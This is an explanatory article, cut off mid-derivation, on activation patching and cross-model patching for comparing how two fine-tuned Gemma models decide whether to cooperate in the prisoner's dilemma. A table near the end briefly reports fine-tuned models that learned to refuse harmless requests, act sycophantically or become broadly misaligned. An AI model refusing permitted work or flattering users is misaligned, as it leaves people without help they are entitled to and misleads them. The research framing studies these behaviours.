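# Activation patching and pathway analysis for comparing how two language models route a moral decision

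## How a language model turns a moral question into an answer

Activation patching and pathway analysis are techniques from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. Activation patching replaces part of a network's internal activity with the corresponding values from another run and measures how the output changes. Pathway analysis traces the connections between the parts that affect the answer, starting from the input text. Researchers can use the two together to find where two language models' internal steps diverge on a moral question, such as whether to cooperate with someone who has just cheated. Comparing the answers is not enough, because two models can reach the same answer through different steps. The methods for such a comparison come from separate papers, and no single study appears to have applied all of them to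 two models with different moral training.

### From text to logits

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Most language models are transformers. A transformer converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers called an embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads and one MLP block.

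Attention heads move information between token positions. At each position, a head assigns a weight to that token and to every earlier one, and the weights sum to one. The head multiplies the vectors at those positions by a matrix learned in training, then adds up the results in proportion to their weights. For example, if a prompt contains the words "they played action1", a head at the last position might put most of its weight on "action1" and so bring information about the opponent's move to the position where the model has to answer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that different matrices control which positions a head draws from and what information it moves, so the two are separable. Further training can change one without changing the other.

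Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks, also called feed-forward blocks, work on one position at a time and process what the heads have collected there. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a head that brings the features for "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" to a single position, where an MLP block combines them into a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge.

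A component, meaning one attention head or one MLP block, adds its output to the vector at a position rather than overwriting it. Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever one component adds stays available to all later ones unless one of them subtracts it. Researchers therefore speak of components "reading from" the stream and "writing to" it.

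At the last position of the prompt, the final state of the stream is a plain sum:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{embedding}} + \sum \text{(head outputs)} + \sum \text{(MLP outputs)}$$

The model multiplies this vector by one more matrix, the unembedding matrix, to get a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, which the model uses to choose its next token. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses this property to split every logit into one contribution per component.

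The difference between two logits splits in the same way. For example, an invented model with two heads and one MLP block is prompted to cooperate or defect. Its decision score at the end of the prompt is the logit of "cooperate" minus the logit of "defect". The embedding contributes 0.1 to that score, one head 1.6, the other head −0.5 and the MLP block 0.8. The total is 2.0, so if these were the only two possible tokens, the model would answer "cooperate" with a probability of about 88 per cent.

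This accounting has two limits. Transformers rescale the stream before the final multiplication, so the contributions add up exactly only if the analyst holds the scaling factor fixed. More seriously, the sum covers only what each component adds directly at the last position. It leaves out the effect of a head that carries the opponent's move to an earlier position, where a later head reads it. Researchers have to intervene on the model to find such components.

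### Patching and ablation inside one model

Ordinary activation patching runs one model three times. In the clean run, the model processes a prompt while researchers store its internal activations. In the corrupted run, it processes an altered prompt that produces a different answer. In the third run, it processes the altered prompt again, but researchers replace the activation at one chosen place with the one stored from the clean run. If the answer moves back towards the clean answer, that place carries information that distinguishes the two prompts.

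*Decoded but Unused* (2026), a study of moral judgments in Google's Gemma models, applies this to sympathetic and condemning accounts of the same event. It measures the result as a recovery ratio:

$$R = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

Each term is the difference between two answer logits, here "Yes" and "No". With a clean score of 3, a corrupted score of −1 and a patched score of 2, the ratio is 3/4, so the patch closes three quarters of the gap between the corrupted and clean scores. The ratio is unstable when those two scores are close, and the study reports it only for dilemmas where they differ by at least 2. Cross-model patching uses the same prompt for both runs but takes each run from a different model.

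Ablation removes a component's contribution instead of importing one. The simplest version sets the component's output to zero. This can mislead, because later components have never received input with that contribution missing, and the model may fail for reasons unrelated to the removed information. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a dataset, and *Decoded but Unused* uses it to avoid this problem. But mean ablation removes only what varies from prompt to prompt, so it doesn't change the effect of a component that pushes equally hard towards "cooperate" on every prompt.

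### Fine-tuning and same-ancestor pairs

Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks to adjust its behaviour. Updating every weight is expensive, and many researchers use low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead. They freeze an original weight matrix $W$ and learn a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices:

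$$W' = W + BA$$

A matrix with 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns holds four million numbers. At rank 64, $B$ is 2,000 by 64 and $A$ is 64 by 2,000, so the adapter holds 256,000 numbers, about 6 per cent as many. The correction can change the matrix's output along at most 64 directions, but the changes along those directions can be large.

Two models trained from the same earlier weights, called a same-ancestor pair, are the natural ones to compare, mainly because of how the residual stream works. Elhage and colleagues explain that the stream has no privileged basis, so one could rotate its coordinates, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Two separately trained models might therefore encode "the opponent cooperated" as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a vector copied from one would be meaningless in the other. Fine-tuned copies of one model start with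 the same coordinates, and training a small adapter is unlikely to change them much.

The idea that two models trained from the same starting weights still share a coordinate system is an assumption, and not everyone relies on it. *Decoded but Unused* studies one Gemma model before and after instruction tuning but does not directly compare directions across the two versions, on the grounds that checkpoints have arbitrarily rotated coordinate systems. This seems more cautious than the rotation argument requires for models with common starting weights, but only an experiment on the specific pair can show how far their coordinates still agree.

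The same study gives another reason to prefer matched pairs, which is that they share an architecture, a tokeniser, a pretraining corpus and a pretraining random seed, so any difference between them must come from later training. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found internal directions in pretrained models that match five categories of moral concern from psychology, including care and fairness. Later training reorganised this structure but did not introduce it. If this holds generally, two models trained from the same pretrained model will share most of their moral representations and differ mainly in how they use them.

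### Models trained on the prisoner's dilemma

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) produced a family of models that suits such a comparison. They fine-tuned copies of Gemma2-2b-it, a small open-weight model from Google already trained to follow instructions, on the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the model's points first and its opponent's second.

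| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Model cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Model defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

On any single move, the model earns 1 point more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the opponent does. But if both players defect, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would each have got if both had cooperated.

The researchers trained versions of the model on the same game with different rewards. The selfish version received its own points. The deontological version, named after the school of ethics that judges actions by rules, received a penalty of 3 whenever it defected against an opponent who had cooperated on the previous move, and zero otherwise. The utilitarian version received the sum of both players' points. Under every reward, an answer outside the two permitted ones scored −6. Other versions trained on the selfish reward combined with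 the deontological penalty, or on the selfish reward first and then a moral one.

Under the utilitarian reward, cooperating always earns 2 more than defecting (6 rather than 4 if the opponent cooperates, and 4 rather than 2 if the opponent defects), so a model can choose without using the previous round. The deontological reward depends on the opponent's previous move, which the prompt states. A model can earn the maximum by checking that move or by cooperating every time.

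Reinforcement learning ran for 1,000 episodes. In the main experiments, the opponent was "tit-for-tat", a fixed strategy that copies the other player's last move. The researchers used LoRA at rank 64, which trained about 5 per cent as many parameters as the original model has. In the prompt, they labelled the choices "action1" and "action2", showed the payoff table and the previous round, and asked which action would bring the highest possible score in points. They did not mention the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation or defection. This wording encouraged selfish play, which the moral rewards had to counteract. Each action label takes two tokens, so if both labels begin with the token "action", the second token of the answer determines the choice.

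The selfish version learned to defect. The deontological version learned to almost never defect against a cooperator. During training it also came to favour cooperation in general, although it received the same reward for either action after its opponent defected. In later tests, with new action labels and an opponent that moved at random, it mostly answered defection with defection and still almost never defected against a cooperator. The utilitarian version almost always cooperated, even in a test game where mutual defection paid each player 4 points and mutual cooperation only 1, so defecting would have scored higher under its own reward. The label "utilitarian" therefore describes how Tennant and colleagues trained the model, without establishing that the model adds up anyone's welfare.

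The deontological and utilitarian models are a convenient pair for comparing mechanisms. Both cooperate after a cooperative move, perhaps for different internal reasons, but they tend to choose differently after a defection. Comparing them with each other also avoids a problem with the untuned ancestor, which often failed to give a permitted answer to the game prompt. Comparing the ancestor with a descendant would mix the effects of moral training with those of learning the answer format. The choice of ablation also matters, because a near-constant policy like the utilitarian one could depend on a constant contribution that mean ablation misses.

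Outside researchers also need open weights to patch a model's activations. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes a similar experiment that fine-tuned GPT-4o into a self-interested player and a morally motivated one, but OpenAI offers that model only through its own service, so outsiders cannot access its activations.

It is unclear how much morality the Gemma models learned. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2" at test time, the models kept choosing the labels they had learned, so the selfish model appeared moral and the moral models appeared less moral. On prompts that described a similar situation without giving payoffs, the models chose more randomly, though each still leaned in the direction of its training. A researcher patching these models could easily locate a preference for a token and mistake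 it for a moral disposition.

Later work has strengthened this doubt. *MoralReason* (2025), which trains models on moral reasoning as well as final answers, argues that the test games are too similar to the training game to establish generalisation. In 2026, *Pedagogical Games* reported that training on numerical games alone could cut harmful actions by up to 35 per cent in unrelated interactive environments. This happened only with iterated public goods games, in which a group decides how much to pay into a common pot, and only when the difficulty of the environment suited the model. Pairwise reciprocity games, which include the two-player prisoner's dilemma, did not have this effect.

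Even a narrow difference in behaviour has a location, however. It may lie in which components act, in what they write, or in how they are connected. Suppose the opponent has just defected, and the deontological model defects in return while the utilitarian model cooperates. A head that retrieves the opponent's last move may be active in only one model. It may instead be active in both but write a different vector into the residual stream in each. Or it may write the same vector in both, and a later component may read that vector in only one of them.

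## Choosing scenarios and scoring the decision

To find such a difference, a researcher first needs to score the decision with a number that patching can change. The score has to reflect the choice itself, not a preference for the label "A" or for whichever option the prompt lists first. The scenarios matter as much as the score, because the score can change for reasons unrelated to morality.

### The decision score

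The decision score $d$, read at the position where the model is about to answer, can be written in logits or in probabilities:

$$d = \text{logit}(\text{cooperate}) - \text{logit}(\text{defect}) = \ln\frac{p(\text{cooperate})}{p(\text{defect})}$$

The two forms are equal because softmax divides by the same total for every token, and the total cancels in the ratio. A positive score means the model favours cooperating.

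A logarithmic score is harder to read than a probability, but probabilities hardly move when a model is already confident. A patch that adds 2 to a score of 0 raises the probability of cooperating (taking the two answers as the only options) from 50 to 88 per cent, while adding 2 to a score of −4 raises it only from 2 to 12 per cent. *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026), a study of moral framing in three open-weight models, uses a logarithmic score for this reason. The probability of "Acceptable" was below 0.1 on 59 per cent of its test items.

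Models can also word the same answer in several ways. Shi therefore adds up the probabilities of four accepting tokens ("Acceptable", "acceptable", "Yes" and "yes") and of four rejecting ones, and takes the difference between the logarithms of the two sums. The choice of answer words can affect which components look important. In *Decoded but Unused*, the internal direction for sympathetic framing lined up about four times as closely with "Yes" minus "No" as with "justified" minus "unjustified".

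Single-token answers are the simplest to score, but a researcher has to check how the tokeniser splits each answer. If the two-token labels used by Tennant and colleagues both start with the token "action", the researcher can append "action" to the prompt and subtract the logit of "2" from the logit of "1". If the first tokens differ, choosing new labels is easier.

A score can also be large when the model would almost certainly give neither answer. For example, probabilities of 0.002 for "cooperate" and 0.0001 for "defect" give a score of 3.0. A report should therefore include the total probability of the permitted answers with every score.

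### Label, wording and order

A single yes/no question ties each verdict to one answer word and one position in the prompt. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these three factors by giving twenty moral dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The study sometimes asked whether the model approved and sometimes whether it opposed, and varied which answer came first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, made up of −0.70 towards the word "no" and −0.21 towards the option printed last.

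Open-weight models, which researchers can patch, have similar biases. *RBCorr* (2026) reports a moderate lean towards "No" across all the models it covers. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, Llama 3.1 8B never chose option 2. Larger and instruction-tuned models usually spread their answers more evenly.

Counterbalancing removes this kind of bias. The researcher puts each scenario to the model twice, once with "A" meaning cooperate and once with "B" meaning cooperate, and computes cooperate minus defect both times. If the two scores are $d_1$ and $d_2$, then

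$$\text{preference} = \frac{d_1 + d_2}{2} \qquad \text{pull towards "A"} = \frac{d_1 - d_2}{2}$$

With scores of 1.8 and 0.6, the preference for cooperating is 1.2 and the pull towards "A" is 0.6. The results have to be converted from labels to meanings before they are averaged, because averaging "A" minus "B" would give 0.6, the bias that averaging was meant to remove. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) converts every result this way before pooling, and also keeps the results for each labelling.

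The effect of every patch also needs to be averaged over both labellings. Suppose a patch changes the two scores from 1.8 and 0.6 to 2.8 and −0.4. The average is still 1.2, so the patch has changed only the pull towards "A", although the first labelling alone would suggest that it added 1.0 to the preference for cooperating.

Consistent answers don't make counterbalancing unnecessary. Huang models the probability of choosing a given course under two opposite formats as

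$$p_\pm = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{w}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\theta$ the model's stance on the dilemma, $m$ the pull of the format and $w$ a measure of how gradually the answer changes with the stance. With $m = 0.2$ and $w = 0.25$, an undecided model ($\theta = 0$) chooses the course 69 per cent of the time under one format and 31 per cent under the other. A decided model ($\theta = 1$) chooses it 99 and 96 per cent of the time, so the bias seems to have gone. On the scale of the decision score, however, the difference is $2m/w = 1.6$ in both cases. A patch can move that 1.6 even in a model that always gives the same answer.

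Averaging over words and positions also fails to detect a preference for affirming whatever the question proposes. GPT-5.6-Luna, run without reasoning, had almost no preference for either word (−0.03) but a preference of 0.42 for the affirmative verdict. Huang could detect this only by replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and then independently varying the labels, their order and the approve/oppose wording. The problem is specific to dilemmas that ask for approval, because a game prompt that asks which action to take has no affirmative answer.

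### Four histories of the prisoner's dilemma

Tennant and colleagues use a prompt that reports one previous round, so there are four possible histories. The table shows how much more a model earns on the current move by cooperating than by defecting, under three of their rewards.

| Previous round | Deontological | Utilitarian | Selfish plus deontological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | +3 | +2 | +2 |
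| Model defected, opponent cooperated | +3 | +2 | +2 |
| Model cooperated, opponent defected | 0 | +2 | −1 |
| Both defected | 0 | +2 | −1 |

After the opponent cooperates, the deontological and utilitarian rewards both favor cooperating, so these histories can show whether two models reach the same answer by different routes. After the opponent defects, the utilitarian reward still favors cooperating, but the deontological reward is the same for either act, so the two rewards never favor opposite acts. If the deontological model defects there, it is following a habit that its reward neither penalized nor reinforced. A researcher should therefore measure both models' scores on all four histories before assuming where they differ.

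The combined reward does oppose the utilitarian one after a defection, but the model trained on it cooperated and defected about equally often across five training runs. This makes it less reliable for the comparison than its reward suggests. Changing the payoffs can also create a conflict. Tennant and colleagues tested their models on another game, Chicken, in which the two players together earn 4 points if both cooperate, 5 if exactly one defects and nothing if both defect. If the opponent has cooperated and will do so again, the utilitarian reward favours defecting and the deontological reward penalises it.

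The first two histories differ only in the model's own last move, and so do the last two. None of the rewards depends on that move, so a component whose effect changes with it is responding to something other than the norm or the total payoff.

A less obvious problem is that the prompt gives each player's points from the previous round. The model got 3 or 4 points if the opponent cooperated and 0 or 1 if the opponent defected, so an attention head that reads the model's points could have the same effect as one that reads the opponent's move. Deleting the clause about points distinguishes the two kinds of head.

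Labels and layout need to vary as well. When Tennant and colleagues reversed both the rows and the columns of the payoff table, the selfish models appeared more cooperative than the moral ones. Combining four histories, two meanings for the labels, two orders for naming the actions and four arrangements of the table gives 64 prompts but only four situations, so error bars computed as if all 64 were independent would be far too narrow. For this reason, Huang treats the dilemma as the unit of analysis and has at most 18 independent cases for any one estimate, despite making 1.35 million model calls.

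Counterbalancing the labels may remove most of the preference these models appear to have for cooperating or defecting. If a selfish model scores −4 when "action2" means defect and +4 when it means cooperate, its average is zero, because it has learned to choose "action2" and has no measurable preference for defecting. Using new labels only partly solves this problem. The models kept their usual behaviour with "action3" and "action4", but the lower number again meant cooperate, so they may have learned to prefer or avoid the lower number. The evaluation also needs to swap the meanings of these labels.

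### What one token leaves out

A decision score doesn't capture a model's reasons for its choice. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave models 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. They sorted the models' written reasons into 16 types, half of them consequentialist (such as saving the most lives) and half deontological (such as treating everyone equally). Two models could save the same people for different types of reasons and still get the same decision scores.

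Whether the models reasoned before or after deciding also changed their decisions. Their average score for saving the larger group, where 1 means always saving it, was 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they decided first and explained afterwards. The explanations they gave after deciding were also more consequentialist than the reasoning they gave before. Tennant and colleagues instruct the model not to explain its answer, so a score from their prompt is comparable to the decide-first condition. A pathway found with that prompt may not be the one the same model uses after writing out an argument.

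If we read the score after a written argument in the prompt, the components that move the score may just be copying the argument's verdict, since most arguments have all but stated one by the end.

Free text is more practical as a check. Huang let models state their decisions in their own words and had a second model record the course chosen in each response. Two families of recording models agreed on 99.3 per cent of the responses. The recorded decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the counterbalanced scores across the model settings tested. One-token answers can therefore show which way a model leans if the researcher balances the format, but they give no information about why.

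### Whether the score measures morality

Patching one attention head might change a model's answer to "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". The head could be responding to moral content, to any judgment of conduct (including judgments about manners or prudence), or to the word "morally". *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) reports an experiment designed to distinguish these possibilities. The experiment covered 14 open-weight models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

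Their materials were pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens. One moral pair is "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". The normative pairs involve prudence (inspecting or forgetting a tent before a camping trip), etiquette, aesthetics or the quality of evidence (verifying or trusting a surprising statistic before citing it) instead of morality. In the descriptive pairs, one thing or situation is better than another, but nobody's conduct is being judged.

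Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories rated 242 pairs, and the researchers kept the 227 on which at least four agreed with the intended category: 80 moral, 107 normative and 40 descriptive. On a scale from 0 to 3, the annotators gave the moral pairs an average moral rating of 2.8 and the normative pairs 0.2.

Each phrase appeared in three frames. One opened with two example sentences, which called a sunny day good and a flat tire bad, and ended with "is morally". Another had the same opening but ended with "is". The third ended with "is morally" but had no examples. The score was the total probability of 14 positive words, such as "acceptable" and "right", minus that of 14 negative ones. The model's preference on a pair was the score of the better phrase minus the score of the worse one.

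Liga and colleagues had already chosen ten heads in each model by patching single heads from the better phrase into the worse one, on an earlier set of 73 moral and 32 descriptive pairs. Comparing the changes in score directly turned out to be misleading, because almost every head had a larger effect on the moral pairs. In Llama 3.2 1B, 442 of the 512 heads would have counted as significantly moral. The researchers therefore divided each head's effect by the total for the pair:

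$$\text{share}_{ih} = \frac{|e_{ih}|}{\sum_{h'} |e_{ih'}|}$$

Here $e_{ih}$ is the effect of head $h$ on pair $i$. If three heads have effects of 0.06, −0.03 and 0.01, their shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and doubling all three effects leaves the shares unchanged.

On the new pairs, the ten heads had about the same share for moral content as for other norms. The researchers also used mean ablation to test whether the models depend on the heads. The table gives both results for the two frames with example sentences.

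| Measurement | Ending in "is morally" | Ending in "is" |
|---|---|---|
| Share on moral pairs divided by share on normative pairs | 1.00 (0.92 to 1.07) | 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) |
| Median preference lost after ablation, moral pairs | 23% | 18% |
| Median preference lost after ablation, normative pairs | 28% | 21% |

Before running the models, the researchers decided that any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 would show no meaningful moral specificity. In the frame without example sentences, the ratio was 1.12, also within that range. When the word "morally" was removed, the heads still carried four to five times the share of ten random heads, so they were not merely detecting that word.

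The original search compared moral phrases with descriptive ones, so the ten heads it found may respond to evaluation in general. Liga and colleagues therefore chose new heads on half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half. With both the examples and the cue, these heads favoured moral pairs by a ratio of 1.04. Heads chosen on normative pairs favoured normative pairs by 1.01, so selecting for morality gained almost nothing.

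The heads may not be specific to judging conduct. They carried about a fifth more of the effect on normative pairs than on descriptive pairs about things. But the researchers also added descriptive pairs about people, such as winning or losing a raffle, and without the cue word, the heads' share on these was the same as on the normative pairs.

Other tests did show effects of moral content. When asked to complete "is a matter of", every model gave the highest probability to the annotators' standard on 81 to 92 per cent of prompts. In seven of the eight smaller models, interfering with an internal direction associated with moral words reduced the preference on moral pairs by 2 to 11 per cent, and on other pairs by less or not at all. The researchers also wrote 23 "twins", such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or your own. The models judged the version that harmed someone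 else more strongly in 11 of 28 combinations of model and frame, and less strongly in none.

The cue word had the most influence on sparse autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned set. The features that Liga and colleagues had identified as moral were 70 to 99 per cent as active on descriptive phrases ending in "is morally" as on moral ones. Without a cue, they were barely active even on moral phrases. A researcher who used only prompts containing "morally" could easily have mistaken these features for moral concepts.

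Liga and colleagues conclude that the models judge every kind of norm through a shared evaluation pathway, with a small contribution from information about which standard applies. The evidence for a shared pathway is strong for these heads and prompts. On 400 one-sentence scenarios from the existing ETHICS benchmark, removing the heads also reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37 to 39 per cent, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for random heads. But the ten heads account for only part of the models' preferences, and the researchers gave even the instruction-tuned models plain text to complete, without the chat format they were trained on.

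When the researchers presented the two phrases as "Option A" and "Option B" and had the model complete "I choose Option", removing the heads weakened the model's preference more than removing any of the random sets in only 6 of the 14 models for moral pairs and 7 for normative ones. In two instruction-tuned models, removing the heads strengthened the preference. So heads that matter when a model calls an act wrong may not matter when it chooses between two labelled acts, and a researcher has to locate the components again for a cooperate/defect score in games like the prisoner's dilemma.

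### Separating reasons from verdicts

When comparing a deontological model with a utilitarian one, a component that pushes towards "no" will look deontological if most of the rule-based scenarios call for "no" and most of the outcome-based ones call for "yes". Shi's dataset of 1,452 items avoids this problem with a two-by-two design. Half of the core questions cite a rule ("Given the social rule that...") and half cite outcomes ("Considering the outcomes and effects on those involved..."), and each half has equal numbers of items with permissive and prohibitive answers.

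Shi trained linear classifiers on the residual stream at the last token and found two nearly independent directions. In Qwen2.5 7B, one direction correlated at 0.90 with the type of question and 0.03 with the verdict. The other correlated at 0.86 with the verdict and 0.02 with the type of question. Llama and Mistral models gave similar results.

It is less clear what the first direction represents. On 32 newly worded items, the classifier identified the question type 59 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for a hand-written list of keywords. An item's source benchmark also partly predicted its question type. Removing the directions had almost no selective effect on the model's judgments. Adding the first direction did change them, but the paper reports opposite signs for what seems to be the same intervention. At layer 10 and equal strength, the score on permissive rule-based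 items rises by 2.0 in one set of results and falls by 1.1 in another. Shi claims only that the models are sensitive to how the question is framed, not that they reason in two moral styles. The balanced design is worth copying even if the directions turn out to track wording.

Surface wording can vary within a single dilemma too. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) kept the choice between one life and five fixed and changed either the mechanism that diverts the trolley (15 prompts) or the identities of the people (16 prompts). The study identified the most active neurons and interpreted them using AI-written descriptions. Some of these descriptions matched the mechanism in the prompt rather than its moral content. The study is observational, with one response per prompt and no interventions, so it cannot show that those neurons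 affected the verdict. Of the 31 responses, 11 gave no definite recommendation, which is a practical difficulty with open-ended dilemmas. A forced choice would produce a decision score for those prompts, but the score might not reflect an answer the model would give if it were not forced to choose.

### Controls for the scenario set

Liga and colleagues' controls have natural counterparts in the prisoner's dilemma. Each of the following changes leaves the action labels and most of the prompt the same.

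| Change to the game prompt | What it helps to identify |
|---|---|
| Ask which action the opponent chose last time | Components that retrieve or copy a label without evaluating anything |
| Replace the opponent with a machine that pays the same points | Components that respond to payoffs when there is nobody to wrong |
| Add "morally" to the question, or remove it | Components that respond to the cue word |
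| Describe the actions as everyday conduct, such as cleaning a shared flat or leaving it to a flatmate | Components tied to the payoff table |

A component that changes the score equally in the original game and in the retrieval question probably helps the model produce answers in general. The version with a machine is harder to interpret, because a model may treat the machine as another player. Independent raters should therefore judge whether each altered scenario still raises a moral issue, as they did for the phrase pairs.

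Researchers also need to find components on one set of scenarios and test them on another, because the components that look strongest on the first set will look that way partly by chance. All the label and layout variants of a situation have to stay in the same set. Four histories are too few to split this way, so researchers also need scenarios with other payoffs and from other games.

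## Copying activations from one model into another

Once two models have balanced decision scores on a set of scenarios, a researcher can test which components produce the difference between them. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced a technique for this, cross-model activation patching, which copies activations between two models that receive the same prompt.

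### The procedure

For example, the donor could be the utilitarian Gemma model that Tennant and colleagues trained, and the recipient could be their deontological one. When the prompt states that the opponent has just defected, the donor tends to cooperate and the recipient tends to defect.

1. Run both models on the prompt and record their decision scores.
2. During the donor's run, store the vector that each component adds to the residual stream at every token position.
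3. Run the recipient on the same prompt, but replace the output of one component with the vectors stored from the donor. The later layers then run as usual, with the recipient's own weights.
4. Record the new decision score.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every component. Then swap the two models' roles and start again.

The procedure pairs each component with the one that has the same layer and number in the other model. This makes sense when the models share an ancestor, because they started with identical weights. The models also need the same tokeniser, so that each position holds the same token in both. For an attention head, the stored vector should be the head's final output to the residual stream. A vector taken before the head's last matrix would pass through the recipient's version of that matrix, which training may have changed.

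Gemma2-2b-it has 26 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP block, which makes 234 components. Patching each one in both directions on 64 versions of the game prompt takes about 30,000 runs, which is practical for a model this small. A useful first check is to copy a model's activations back into the same model. This should leave its logits exactly unchanged, as it did in *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026).

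### The transfer fraction

The transfer fraction is the recovery ratio with two models in place of two prompts, so it measures the share of the gap between their scores that a patch closes:

$$T = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{recipient}}{\text{donor} - \text{recipient}}$$

Suppose the donor scores +3.0 and the recipient scores −1.0, a gap of 4.0. Copying one head's activations from the donor raises the recipient's score to +0.6. This closes 1.6 of the gap, so T is 0.40. Copying the same head's activations from the recipient lowers the donor's score to +2.2, which closes 0.8 of the gap, a share of 0.20.

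A value of 0 means the patch had no effect on the score, and 1 means it closed the whole gap. T can be negative if the patch moves the recipient's score further from the donor's, or greater than 1 if it overshoots. The components' T values don't have to add up to 1. For example, if an early head passes a signal to a later MLP block, patching either one may close the same part of the gap.

A patch can also change the score by damaging the recipient. *Test, then Route* (2026) guards against this when copying activations between prompts. It uses the same formula as the transfer fraction but also counts changes in the predicted answer, ignoring any that leave less than 30 per cent of the probability on the two permitted answers. The same threshold would work for a choice between "cooperate" and "defect".

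Like the recovery ratio, T is unstable when the two scores are close. If the scores are 1.1 and 1.0, a patch that moves the recipient's score by 0.05 has a T of 0.5, and one that moves it by 0.3 has a T of 3. A few such scenarios can distort an average. Suppose a patch changes the score by 1.6 in one scenario, where the gap is 4.0, and by 0.2 in another, where the gap is 0.1. The values of T are 0.4 and 2.0, which average 1.2. Dividing the total change by the total gap gives 0.44, which describes the patch much better, but this works only if the gaps have the same sign.

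The gap between the two models' scores can also be small even when their components differ greatly. After a cooperative move, for example, the deontological and utilitarian models may have similar scores because one component adds 1.5 more to the score in the deontological model while another adds 1.5 less. T would be meaningless here, but the raw changes in the decision score would reveal both components, so researchers should report those as well. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the difference between logits as a score partly because it can detect components that make the answer less likely.

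### Why the two directions give different results

A patch can change the decision score by different amounts in the two directions, because later components respond to what the patched component writes, and their response depends on everything else in the residual stream. The amounts would be the same if the score were a plain sum of fixed contributions.

Suppose two heads signal "cooperate" in the donor and neither does in the recipient. If a later MLP block responds when at least one head signals, copying one head into the recipient closes the whole gap, but silencing that head in the donor has no effect because the other still signals. If the MLP block responds only when both heads signal, copying one head into the recipient has no effect, and silencing it in the donor closes the whole gap. Shares of 0.40 and 0.20, as in the earlier example, would fit a head for which the donor has a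 partial substitute.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes the two directions of copying as tests of sufficiency and necessity. Copying a component's activations from donor to recipient tests whether that component is enough to produce the donor's behaviour in an otherwise unchanged recipient. Copying from recipient to donor tests whether the donor's behaviour depends on that component.

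In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) used both directions to compare models before and after LoRA fine-tuning. They copied the key-value cache, which stores what attention heads can read from earlier tokens, rather than single components. They tested 12 trained behaviours in three models with up to 8 billion parameters. The table shows where most of the behaviours fell.

| | Fine-tuned model loses the behaviour when it uses the base model's cache | Fine-tuned model keeps the behaviour |
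|---|---|---|
| **Base model gains the behaviour from the fine-tuned model's cache** | Answering in German, refusing harmless requests, sycophancy, broad misalignment after training on bad advice | Reasoning step by step, in Llama |
| **Base model does not gain it** | Misalignment in Qwen, if the copied cache leaves out the last token of the prompt | Extracting records as JSON, parsing sentences, converting spelling to pronunciation |

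The top right cell is the least convincing because the base Llama model often reasoned step by step anyway. The other two corners of the table contrast more clearly. Training on habits and dispositions mostly changed how the models processed the prompt, while training on skills mostly changed how they generated the answer.

A tendency to cooperate seems closer to a disposition than to a skill, so the Gemma models trained on the prisoner's dilemma may also depend on their own cache. If so, patching only the last position of the prompt would miss much of the difference. This is a guess, however, and when Loos and Eberle used higher learning rates or trained all the weights, their fine-tuned models depended less on their own cache.

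### Copying the whole residual stream

A quicker method is to copy the donor's entire residual stream after one layer, at every position, and repeat this for each layer. Gemma2-2b-it would need 26 patched runs per prompt and direction instead of 234. A high transfer fraction at a layer doesn't show that the two models differ there.

Every later layer computes its output from the stream. Once the donor's stream has replaced the recipient's at all positions, nothing from the recipient's earlier layers can affect the answer. If $D_i$ and $R_i$ are the donor's and recipient's layers, a patch after layer $\ell$ of a model with $L$ layers produces

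$$\text{hybrid}_\ell = R_L \circ \cdots \circ R_{\ell+1} \circ D_\ell \circ \cdots \circ D_1$$

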